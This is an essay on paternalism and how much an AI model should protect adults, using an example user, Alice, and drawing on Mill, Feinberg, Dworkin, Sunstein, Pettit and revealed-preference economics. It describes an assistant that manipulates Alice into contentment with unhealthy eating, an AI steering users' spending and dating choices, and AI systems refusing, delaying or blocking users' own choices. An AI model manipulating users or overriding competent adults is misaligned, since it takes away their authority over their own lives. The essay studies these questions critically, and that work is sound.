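# Can people reliably say what is good for them? Paternalism, preference and how much an AI should protect adults

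## How much should an AI protect adults from their own choices?

Adults ask AI systems for advice on food, money, medicine and love, and some now let a system order dinner or pay bills for them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than one billion people who use a standalone AI system each month. Some requests look bad for the person making them. The system can then help as asked, warn, stall, refuse or step in. Its protection level (not an established technical term) is how far it goes to keep an adult from harming their own interests. Philosophers have long debated the same choice for doctors, friends and governments, usually under the name of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for that person's own good.

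Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate most of the difficulty with a small example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. Should the assistant follow her original request or her new one?

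The answer depends on whether the assistant goes by her choice tonight, her literal words or her earlier request. Her choice of fast food is a reason to place tonight's order, but not to change the standing rule. She also told the assistant to disregard the earlier request, so if it takes her literally, it drops the rule for good and doesn't bring it up next week. The earlier request itself supports refusing the order, and she presumably made it because she expected an evening like this one.

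Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction. During training it learns that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them and supports her routine unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly content. "Final Alice" endorses what happened, though "Initial Alice" might find it horrifying and call it manipulation. The story is invented, and the paper uses it mainly to motivate a formal model of changing preferences. But it shows a weakness in judging an AI by how pleased people are afterwards, because the assistant itself produced the contentment that would count in its favour. We still can't ignore later satisfaction, since people sometimes stop worrying about their health because the worry was excessive, and they are right to be glad of it.

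### From giving information to preventing the act

Alice's assistant has options besides ordering the food or refusing. Public health already lays out such options on an "intervention ladder". The version in *Responding to public health threats*, a 2022 guide from the UK's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, ranks what a state can do about a threat like COVID-19, from doing nothing, through monitoring and providing information, to removing choice altogether. An older wording, in Hampshire County Council's *The Ladder of Intervention*, has more everyday examples, such as taxing cigarettes or taking unhealthy foods out of shops.

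That ladder is for governments dealing with whole populations. It has no rung for asking again, delaying, or alerting someone else, all of which an assistant dealing with one person at a time can easily do. The steps below adapt the ladder for such an assistant.

| Step | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Inform | A user asks about a short-term loan, and the assistant includes the yearly interest rate in its answer. |
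| Warn | A user plans to drink on top of sleeping pills, and the assistant tells them plainly that the mix is dangerous. |
| Ask again | A user tells the assistant to delete ten years of family photos, and it asks whether they are sure. |
| Delay | A user dictates a furious resignation letter at two in the morning, and the assistant holds it until breakfast. |
| Refuse to help | A user wants a plan for a two-week fast, and the assistant declines to write one. |
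| Alert someone else | A user says they have stopped taking their heart medicine, and the assistant messages their sister. |
| Prevent | A user tries to move their savings to a betting site, and the assistant, which controls the account, blocks the transfer. |

The order is approximate. Telling a user's sister about the user's medicine may well be more intrusive than blocking a single purchase, and a one-day delay amounts to prevention if the offer expires tonight.

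Refusing help and preventing an act are close together in the table, but they affect the person differently. If an assistant refuses to order Alice's burger, she can still phone the restaurant, as she could without an assistant, whereas freezing her payment card takes that option away. The difference shrinks as people come to depend on the system. If Alice can pay only through her assistant, its refusal prevents her from buying the burger. Withholding help can also count as paternalism under the account in *Internal and External Paternalism*, which covers omissions as well as acts, as long as they limit someone's liberty or interfere with their decision-making.

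Doing nothing is the bottom rung of the ladder, but the Nuffield guide describes it as "still an active choice, rather than a default option". In the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Intervention ladder informs Lords behaviour change report*, the Council's director, Hugh Whittall, said that doing nothing will often have adverse consequences for many people, and that a government may need stronger measures from the start, depending on the evidence. Setting an AI agent to give no protection is also a choice with consequences. The point applies with more force here because an assistant that silently places Alice's order has taken part, while a government that does nothing about fast food merely leaves people alone with it.

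The picture of a ladder can also mislead, because it suggests that each step up takes away some of the person's freedom. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticises the assumption, built into the Nuffield version, that people have most autonomy when nobody intervenes. It proposes a two-sided ladder, on which an intervention can increase autonomy or reduce it. (*Snakes and ladders* goes further and rejects the ladder as a tool for policy decisions.) Both papers concern the state, but the criticism also applies to AI. If Alice has forgotten her own rule, an AI that asks "You asked me to stop you doing this. Do you still want that?" gives her more control over her life.

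Even at the lowest steps of the ladder, an AI can end up deciding a good deal for people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, describes a pattern in which users kept asking the AI's permission on spending, substance use, dating and careers, with questions like "is this okay". The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do, and users frequently adopted its standards without reasoning independently about them. The study rates this pattern as moderate. The exchanges ran from around ten turns to more than 200, and the AI didn't refuse or block anything in them.

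### Three theories of a person's good

An assistant can't protect Alice's interests without some idea of what they are. Philosophers discuss such interests in terms of *well-being*, which means how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into the usual three types, which differ on whether people can be wrong about their own good.

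Hedonism holds that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. On this view Alice can easily be mistaken about what *will* please her, say by overrating tonight's burger against years of poor health. It is much harder to see how she could be wrong that she is enjoying the burger as she eats it. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their actually doing it. Many people would not plug in. A hedonist has to accept that the soothed Alice is doing well, provided the soothing does not cause her more pain later, and some hedonists accept conclusions like this. The encyclopedia entry warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at Nozick's example.

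Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists helped make these theories dominant because choices seemed to reveal desires, while pleasure was hard to measure. In the simplest version, only present desires count, so people can be wrong about how to get what they want but hardly about what to want. This is hard to believe of an enraged boy who wants to shoot himself to get back at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub. Wider versions count desires across a whole life, but Derek Parfit showed a problem with adding them all up. He imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for it every morning. Taking it would satisfy a great many desires without making life any better. One solution is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. Alice's wish to be healthy may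 then outrank her wish for fries, so she can go wrong by her own standards. Another is to count only what a person would want if fully informed.

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. These theories leave the most room for people to be wrong about what is good for them. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If she really is informed and free of neurosis, an informed-desire theorist seems bound to call that the best life for her, while a list theorist can reply that she is wasting it. An obvious objection is that list theories are elitist. Some defenders answer with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit a person only if that person also enjoys or wants them. Others put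 autonomy on the list, so that overriding Alice's choice deprives her of something good even when her dinner turns out healthier.

On all three theories, people can be wrong about their own good, at least about what will bring it about. The theories differ on how far people can also be wrong about what their good is, so an assistant that assumes Alice is wrong about hers has already taken a side.

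### Knowing better and having the right to decide

None of this shows that others may interfere when people don't know what is good for them. According to the encyclopedia entry, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself, and someone could hold a highly élitist view of the good life while supporting a strict ban on paternalism. On some readings, John Stuart Mill came close to this position.

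*Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) describes the case of Fatima, who loves loud concerts. Her doctors have told her that she may lose her hearing within the year unless she wears earplugs, but she has ignored them, and there is another show tonight. Even if the doctors are right and she will regret ignoring them, we would still need a further argument to show that anyone has the right to keep her at home.

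In Cato Unbound (2006), the philosopher David Estlund called inferring authority from expertise alone the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He was debating with the economist Bryan Caplan whether economically educated people should have more political power, and he proposed that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to it. This doesn't transfer perfectly to an AI assistant, because laws bind everyone, whereas users can often switch an assistant off or pick another. But one system may serve millions of people who disagree about what a good life is, which is close to the situation Estlund had in mind.

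In practice, the two questions get mixed together. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training AI models from written principles, includes a sample principle that a model should make overlooked risks clear and then respect the user's choice. In the terms of the table above, the model may inform and warn, and should then help unless the conduct is genuinely harmful. The reasons given for the principle include a claim about knowledge, that users are capable of determining what is good for them, and a claim about authority, that overriding users on matters legitimately theirs usurps a choice that does not belong to the model. Research showing that people often misjudge their own good would weaken the first claim but not the second.

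A person can also give an assistant some authority over their choices, whether or not it knows better than they do what is good for them. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that users consent to, where they authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from goals that others define or enforce on their behalf. They add that rejecting paternalism does not commit anyone to satisfying every preference. This seems right, and it explains why a refusal might be acceptable from Alice's assistant and insulting from a stranger's. But it does not settle what the assistant should do tonight, because Alice has withdrawn the authorisation she gave.

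### Decision-making capacity

Law and medicine must settle every day who has the authority to make a choice, and their main tool is *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, which deals with medical decisions, lists four abilities that nearly all theorists require: expressing a choice, understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that those facts apply to oneself, and reasoning about the options. The entry illustrates appreciation, the least obvious of the four, with an elderly woman who has gangrenous feet. She can repeat back that her surgeons want to amputate and think she may otherwise die, but she does not believe this applies to her and talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

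The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, uses a similar test. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain, use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. Under the Act, others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that they lack it, and may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision.

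A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. The same patient may be able to decide about a blood test but not about surgery, or be confused after a dose of medicine and clear an hour later. The abilities involved come in degrees, but the verdict has to be yes or no because it settles who has the final say. Most theorists also want the test to be neutral about values, assessing how a person decides rather than what they decide. A dialysis patient who prefers death to more treatment would not fail for that reason alone. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert disagree with this neutrality. They discuss a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of deep fear, though it helped her before. Her reasoning fits what she currently cares about most, but they would still declare her incompetent. Critics reply that a standard based on what "most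 reasonable people" would choose puts adults with unusual values at risk of being overruled, which seems to be the greater danger.

A second dispute is whether the ability required of a patient should rise with the stakes. Some theorists would demand more ability from a patient who refuses a safe, life-saving treatment than from one who accepts it, because a mistaken refusal does much more harm. Opponents find it strange that a person's capacity should vary with the consequences. They argue that a cook who gets nine out of ten omelettes right is no worse a cook when a place at chef school depends on the next one. The encyclopedia entry grants that the higher bar seems to be about protection rather than ability. Wanting to protect patients is reasonable, but the higher bar means that a judgement about how much to protect someone can enter a test meant to measure only whether they can decide.

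The test gives a fairly clear result for Alice. Wanting fast food against medical advice is not evidence of incapacity, so she is still presumed to have capacity and has the final say over her dinner, unless her earlier request changed that. The test doesn't settle whether the dinner is good for her. If she lacked capacity, the Act would still require anyone deciding for her to consider her past and present wishes. They could restrain her only if they reasonably believed it necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to how likely and serious that harm was.

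Children are a different case because many legal systems presume that adults have the capacity to make their own medical decisions, but extend this presumption only to children who meet certain criteria. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, confines the debate over hard paternalism (overriding even a voluntary and informed choice) to competent adults, "human beings in the maturity of their faculties". An assistant that hid Alice's sweets would be overriding a competent adult's choice, which a parent who hides a child's sweets is not doing.

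Harm to others differs for another reason. If Alice asks her assistant to unlock the car after she has drunk a bottle of wine, "it's my life" no longer answers the objection, because the other people on the road have not agreed to the risk. Hampshire County Council's *The Stewardship Model* describes Nuffield's model of the state's role, which lists reducing the risks that people impose on each other as a separate aim from helping them overcome their own unhealthy habits. Real requests often involve risks both to the user and to others. If Alice's daughter eats whatever Alice orders, for example, the assistant has reasons to be cautious for the daughter's sake.

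## Paternalism and the case for and against it

An assistant that refuses Alice's request for a burger to protect her health looks paternalistic. Philosophers disagree about whether it is, largely because they disagree about what makes paternalism objectionable.

### What counts as paternalism

The usual starting point is Gerald Dworkin's definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing or omitting something if this interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, Y has not consented, and X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. Clear cases of interference include threats, lies and withholding information that Y has a right to.

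The condition that a paternalistic act must interfere with someone's liberty causes the most trouble. Dworkin imagines a woman who hides her sleeping pills so that her husband, who may be suicidal, can't take them. She acts for his good and without his consent, but the pills are hers, and it isn't obvious that his liberty extends to them. He also imagines a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves the money to a sibling to spend in the first child's interests. The first child never had a legal claim to the inheritance, so the father doesn't seem to interfere with that child's liberty. A shop that stops selling cigarettes for its customers' sake is in much the same position.

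An AI that declines to help could fall on either side. A company that offers a free chatbot arguably owes nobody a fasting plan, so its refusal to write one resembles the father's will. A user who pays an assistant to run errands has some claim to having them done. To classify a refusal, we first have to decide what help the user was entitled to, which is a moral question. Dworkin accepts that if applying the definition requires answering moral questions, the concept of paternalism is not purely descriptive.

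Nudges are another hard case. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, use it for any change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives, such as putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria. Dworkin argues that a nudge can fail to meet the liberty condition for paternalism, since a warning on a cigarette packet takes no liberty or autonomy from smokers. He thinks "benevolence" would describe such measures just as well. It is less clear whether hidden nudges leave autonomy intact. One proposal he discusses is that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if, once she knew about it, she would reject its influence and it would then stop working on her.

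The other two conditions, lack of consent and motive, also matter for AI. Acting without consent includes acting without the person's knowledge, so an assistant that silently drops burger bars from Alice's search results meets the first condition even though she never objected. A company that trains its assistant to refuse questions about fasting because it fears lawsuits doesn't meet the second. Many real refusals presumably have several motives, and Dworkin asks whether "only because" is too strict.

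In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Seana Shiffrin gives a different account of what makes paternalism wrong. She argues that I treat you paternalistically when I substitute my judgement or agency for yours, in a matter that is legitimately yours to control, because I regard mine as superior. I can do this without reducing your liberty or aiming at your good. For example, it would be paternalistic to refuse to help a friend build shelves because he relies on other people too much. It would also be paternalistic for an assistant to refuse to order Alice's dinner because it thinks she has misjudged what she should eat, even if she can phone the restaurant herself.

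Jonathan Quong's account in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) is narrower. He keeps the requirement that the paternalist aims at the other person's good, and adds that the paternalist must doubt the person's ability to decide well even with the relevant information. In his view, acting on that doubt fails to treat them as a free and equal adult who can plan and pursue a life. Telling Alice how much salt is in the burger is not paternalistic on this account, because the speaker assumes only that she lacks a fact.

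These accounts explain why people resent refusals even when they lose almost nothing. They also imply that the same refusal can be paternalistic or not, depending on the reason for it. Shiffrin argues that a court may decline to enforce a grossly unfair contract because it doesn't want to assist exploitation, without doubting the weaker party's judgement. A developer might likewise refuse to let its system take part in dangerous fasts. But this reason is easy to abuse, since anyone who thinks a fast is bad for the person fasting can claim that they just don't want to be involved. The accounts are also less convincing when the person shares the unflattering judgement. Alice told her assistant that she chooses badly in the evenings, so she has little reason to feel insulted if it takes that into account.

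### Mill's case against interference

The case for paternalism, as Arneson (1998) summarises it in *Paternalism*, is that there is no reason to stand by while people harm themselves if someone could stop them. He describes two replies from liberals. One is that allowing paternalism will, over time, either do net harm or achieve less than never allowing it would. The other is that paternalism violates people's right of autonomy, whatever its consequences.

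John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic source for the liberal side. Mill held that when competent adults put only their own interests at risk, others may advise, persuade or avoid them, but not compel them. His several arguments for this rest on different premises.

One argument against paternalism is that people who overrule adults for their own good will tend to get it wrong. Each adult cares more about how their own life goes than almost anyone else does, and knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Whoever overrules them has to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and even true ones are easy to misapply to someone you know only from the outside.

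A separate argument is that choosing has value in itself. Mill thought that judgement and self-control, like muscles, improve only with use, and that people use them only when they choose. He conceded that others might guide someone onto a good path and keep them from harm without that person using these abilities, but he asked what such a person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He also thought that a way of living can be best for someone because it is their own, even if it isn't the best in itself. If so, Alice loses something when others decide for her, even if they decide correctly and she would have been mistaken.

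Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that the public will probably do it badly and pick the wrong things to interfere with. When conduct harms others, members of a majority only have to judge their own interests, but on personal conduct their view is at best some people's opinion of what is good for other people, and often just distaste. Mill's examples include the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and theatre where they had the power.

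These arguments probably don't support the near-absolute ban Mill wanted. In *Paternalism*, an early essay on Mill, Dworkin objects that an argument from consequences can establish only a presumption against interfering. If interference usually does harm, we should look for the cases where it doesn't. Mill's best answer is that nobody can reliably identify those cases in advance, which would favour a rule without exceptions. Dworkin also argues that valuing free choice still leaves a significant range of cases in which we may overrule people for their own good.

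### If the protector knows more

Mill was thinking of neighbours and magistrates. An AI assistant with Alice's blood tests, bank statements and five years of her messages has more than an outsider's view of her, and it may well predict her cholesterol, or even her regret on Sunday, better than she can. To that extent, Mill's premise about knowledge fails. But the assistant's advantage is uneven. It can predict exactly what a burger will do to her arteries without being able to tell how much dinner with her sister matters to her, and much of its evidence about the dinner comes from what she has chosen and said.

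Mill's distrust of those who interfere holds up better, because a protector with more information can still mistake its own tastes, or its developer's, for the user's good. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that systems designed to encourage flourishing can contain hidden normative beliefs, push users towards a limited set of values and present these nudges as benevolent. A popular assistant would apply its prejudices to everyone who uses it, far more people than a prejudiced magistrate could make miserable in one town. Mill's fear that public opinion was making people all alike seems apt here.

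Choosing for oneself keeps its full value even when a protector knows better, since that value never depended on the chooser being right. The users who kept asking an AI whether their spending or dating was "okay" were arguably giving up the practice in choosing that Mill cared about, even if every answer was sensible. This reason against interfering is weak in some cases, though. People learn little judgement from accidentally deleting family photos, and a fatal dose prevents all later choices. So a well-informed protector has stronger grounds to interfere than Mill's magistrate had, but still needs to show that the gain is worth the loss of a choice.

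### Bridges, slavery and voluntary choices

Mill himself allowed some interference. If a man starts across an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this didn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, Mill thought others should warn him and then let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

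The bridge example justifies less intervention by AI systems than one might expect, because an assistant already talking to someone nearly always has time to warn them. A better analogy may be an AI agent about to carry out an instruction almost instantly, such as transferring Alice's savings to what looks like a fraudulent account. The agent can reasonably pause to find out whether she knows what she is doing.

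Mill also agreed that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom," Mill wrote. The exception is narrow, because without an enforceable contract the man can still work for his would-be master for as long as he likes. But Mill admitted that his reasoning applies far more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of preventing people from taking mind-destroying drugs, which restricts their autonomy now to preserve it later. If the exception covered every choice that narrows one's later options, it would include marrying and having children, and little of the rule would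 remain.

Joel Feinberg developed the idea behind Mill's bridge example into a general position called soft paternalism. It allows others to intervene when a person's choice isn't sufficiently voluntary, for instance because the person is misinformed, drunk or under pressure, or when they need to find out whether it is. If the choice is voluntary, they must respect it. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary the greater the risk and the harder the harm is to reverse.

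In one of his examples, a Mr Roe asks his doctor for a drug that will harm him. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, he is making a factual mistake and the doctor can act on the better evidence. If Roe says he wants to harm himself, this is odd enough to call for some investigation. But if he says he knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, it is much harder to deny that he is choosing voluntarily, and a soft paternalist who finds no other sign of impairment has to let him go ahead.

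This gives plausible results for an assistant. A single burger does little harm, so Alice's choice is voluntary enough even when she is tired and hungry. Deleting ten years of photos is irreversible, so it is reasonable for the assistant to ask her again. It would need to check more carefully before moving her savings to a betting site at three in the morning.

Critics can object to the sliding scale, as they do to requiring more decision-making capacity when the stakes are high, that how voluntary a choice is shouldn't depend on its consequences. Feinberg can answer that higher stakes change only how voluntary we require the choice to be. The scale can still be abused, because a hard paternalist could set the requirement so high that hardly any dangerous choice meets it, then block whatever they like while claiming only to check that the choice is voluntary. A soft paternalist should therefore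 be able to say what would satisfy them. An assistant that asks "are you sure?" for the fifth time is probably no longer trying to find out whether the choice is voluntary.

### From bans to nudges

Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2012). She starts from psychological research showing that people predictably choose badly by their own standards. Information often doesn't fix this, as smokers generally know that smoking kills, and nudges don't protect people who ignore them. Conly argues that if we care about people getting what they want from life, the law should sometimes take the bad option away. She would ban cigarettes, for example. She thinks a ban is justified only if the activity really conflicts with people's long-term ends and the ban works, has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and is the most efficient way to get the result.

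Conly wants to correct people's choice of means, not their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls paternalism about means weak and paternalism about ends strong, and illustrates the difference with a man about to jump out of a window. A weak paternalist may restrain him if he believes he will float gently to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may restrain him if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

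With smoking, means and ends are hard to separate. A smoker might value the pleasure more than the years of life she could lose, in which case the ban imposes an end on her after all. In his 2013 review of Conly's book, Sunstein agreed with her that governments can't keep entirely within Mill's limits, but thought that a full count of costs and benefits would usually favour measures that leave people free to choose. A national ban also restricts people for whom the activity is not a mistake. An assistant could in principle avoid part of this objection by restricting only users who are acting against their own ends, but it would need to be able to tell who they are.

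Kantians object that denying adults their own decisions, however mistaken, treats them as mere means to their own good. Conly answers that a law does not insult people by recognising a weakness everyone has. This seems to me a fair answer for legislators, who have to live under the bans they pass, but a worse one for an AI that overrules its users because it is supposed not to share their weakness.

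Thaler and Sunstein call their alternative to bans "libertarian paternalism". It is libertarian because nudges remove no options and make none significantly harder or more expensive to choose. It is paternalist because nudges are meant to serve the person's good as she herself sees it. This assumes that she has a settled view of her own good. For example, more staff save for a pension when employers enrol them by default and let them leave easily. Thaler and Sunstein also claim that influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to arrange its food somehow, and any arrangement makes some choices more likely than others.

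The claim that some influence is unavoidable is plainly true of an assistant. When Alice asks where to eat, it has to name some restaurant first. When a patient asks about an operation, it has to phrase the risk somehow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people are more likely to accept surgery when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. That doesn't make deliberate steering harmless. The assistant could give the patient both figures and ask Alice how she wants the restaurants sorted.

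Critics object that nudges often work without people noticing, and that some exploit faulty reasoning or are manipulative. The charge of manipulation is hard to assess, partly because people apply it selectively. In experiments that Dworkin describes, respondents on the political left and right mostly supported nudges when the examples fit their own side's agenda and opposed them when the examples fit the other side's. Secrecy is easier to fix. In a 2014 study of end-of-life care, a default worked just as well when the researchers told participants that the researchers had chosen it because defaults are usually effective. This is one study in one setting, but an assistant can easily explain itself, for example by saying, "I've listed lighter meals first because you asked me to look after your health."

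In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein discusses AI tools that could help consumers who lack information or neglect costs they will bear later, such as the fuel bills that come with a cheap car. Because consumers care about different things, he wants such tools to leave them largely free to choose. He also warns that self-interested or ill-informed actors could use the tools to exploit people's biases, and that the AI may have its own biases, perhaps including some that humans don't have.

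The philosopher Matthieu Queloz has raised a similar worry, that someone could use personalised AI advisers to manipulate users where power is unequal. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that his own blueprint for such advisers should rule out interference by third parties if it is honoured. Users would still depend on someone else choosing to honour it.

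### Protection at someone else's discretion

That dependence is itself objectionable according to republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy whose best-known living defender is Philip Pettit. For Pettit, you are free when nobody dominates you, and someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices you are in a position to make. A horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose can go where it likes, but it isn't free, because the rider could pull the reins at any time.

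Robert Sparrow applied this idea in 2023 to a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people and well disposed towards them. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which in condensed form are:

1. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us.
2. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us, even if it never does interfere.
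3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI could interfere arbitrarily even if it acted only for our benefit, since a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. In Pettit's sense, power over people is arbitrary when they don't control it, even if it is neither random nor malicious. Someone who overrides you based on their own interpretation of your interests therefore dominates you, even if their interpretation is better than yours. Unlike Mill's argument from knowledge, this objection applies even to a protector that is always right.

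The definition also suggests a better reply. If only uncontrolled power is arbitrary, a protector that people control doesn't dominate them. When an assistant blocks Alice's card under a rule that she wrote and can change, it interferes with her without dominating her. Sparrow thinks it isn't enough for an AI to ask people what they want and listen to their deliberations. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that fails to convince them, but a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to limit its power. His conclusion therefore holds for an AI that nobody could stop, but not for every AI that protects people.

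Luck instead denies that we should want to be completely free. He points out that Sparrow's argument would also show that we shouldn't want a perfectly good God to exist. In his view, we should want "optimal" freedom, which allows for a dominator that interferes only for the right reasons. He imagines an AI that stops a decadent humanity from attacking every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. But that AI prevents harm to others, which Mill would also allow. Luck's other example is parents, who dominate their children, and he grants that adults lack the vulnerability that makes this permissible. Neither example gives competent adults a reason to welcome something that can overrule them for their own good.

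Today's assistants are much easier to stop than a superintelligence would be. Alice can delete hers, although this protects her less if it holds her passwords and accounts, or if the developer can change its rules without asking her. But if she can lift the block on her card whenever she likes, it will do little on the evenings she set it up for. If she can't, then on those evenings she is subject to a power she doesn't control, even though she created it.

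## What choices reveal about a person's good

After a year of running Alice's errands, her assistant has a record of what she orders, buys and cancels. If that record showed what was good for her, the assistant could serve her interests just by giving her more of what she already chooses, and would rarely have reason to overrule her. Economists have spent almost ninety years working out what such a record can show.

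### What consistent choices prove

Paul Samuelson wanted a theory of consumer behavior that didn't depend on measuring satisfaction, which nobody could observe. In 1938 he proposed starting from purchases instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say she has a *revealed preference* for the one she bought.

The method fails if a shopper's purchases contradict each other. Samuelson therefore added the condition that someone who buys basket A when she could afford B never buys B when she could afford A. This condition is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference.

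Suppose apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and a shopper buys four apples and one orange for $9. One apple and four oranges would have cost $6. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and four oranges, again for $9, although last week's basket would now cost $6. Each week she turned down a cheaper basket that she chose in the other week. If she prefers more fruit to less, no fixed ranking of baskets is consistent with both purchases.

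Some contradictions appear only over several choices, as when someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom (1950) rules out such cycles, and a later version, the generalised axiom, also allows for ties. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases contains no such contradiction, we can construct a ranking on which every purchase was the best the person could afford.

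So consistent choices fit some ranking, but they don't show that the ranking has anything to do with well-being. Someone who always spends as much as possible on cigarettes chooses consistently. Inconsistency is also weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks, since the shopper with the oranges may just have had a guest who likes them.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman tested how consistently 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel made choices. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that a fair coin flip would determine which account paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round, as the prices of the fruit did.

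The researchers scored each participant by the share of the budgets left after shrinking them just enough to remove the contradictions, so a score of 1 means perfect consistency. The fruit shopper would score about 0.67, because her contradiction disappears once we cut both $9 budgets to $6. The participants averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a cut of about 12%. Scores varied widely, and a score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for income and education.

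The link with wealth suggests that the test measures something useful, though it is only a correlation. But the same experiment shows how someone can be consistent and wrong. A participant who always put everything in the first account would score a perfect 1, even though in rounds where the second account offered more money at the same odds, she would be choosing the smaller payoff. Choi and his co-authors checked for such choices separately, but to do so they had to assume that people prefer more money to less, which the consistency axioms don't imply.

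### Belief, habit and commitment

Philosophers have objected that even perfectly consistent choices needn't reveal what someone prefers, let alone what is good for them. Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo chose to die because he thought Juliet was dead, and it would be absurd to conclude that he preferred death to a life with her. If Alice keeps buying a cereal that she wrongly believes is low in sugar, the assistant can learn little from her purchases about how much sugar she wants.

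Amartya Sen objects that people sometimes choose what they expect to be worse for them, out of what he calls commitment. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, then complains when the second takes the large apple. The first boy says he would have taken the small one himself, so the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, and wouldn't have liked it any better.

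Manners can also make sensible people look inconsistent. In another of Sen's examples, a guest takes an apple from a bowl of several but declines the last one, so her choices seem to contradict each other about whether she prefers an apple to nothing. Habit also makes choices hard to interpret. Someone who has paid for an unused gym membership for three years may want to be a member, or may never have got round to cancelling.

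Many economists accept all this and still rely on choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), argue that standard economics never claimed that choices make people happy. They say it aims to explain and predict behaviour, so it needs no theory of what goes on in people's heads. Another common defence is that choices are the least intrusive evidence. A shop can learn from its sales records without asking customers about their motives, and customers who spend their own money have less reason to choose what sounds best.

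This defence is persuasive for coffee, which people buy often and can judge at once, but much weaker for rare or complicated choices. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) discuss the common practice of estimating how much people value a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. People who take such jobs aren't typical, and the method assumes that they can weigh tiny changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that revealed preferences are not automatically better evidence than what people say.

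Watching someone's behaviour can also be intrusive. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries to infer *why* people act as they do. For example, it might infer that a student who has ChatGPT do her homework wants to learn but has taken on too much. The system tracked 12 people's computer use for at least four days each, and participants judged that an agent using its inferences met their underlying needs better. An assistant might learn a great deal about Alice from a year of such observation, but this would be far more intrusive than asking her a question.

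### The same behaviour, different wants

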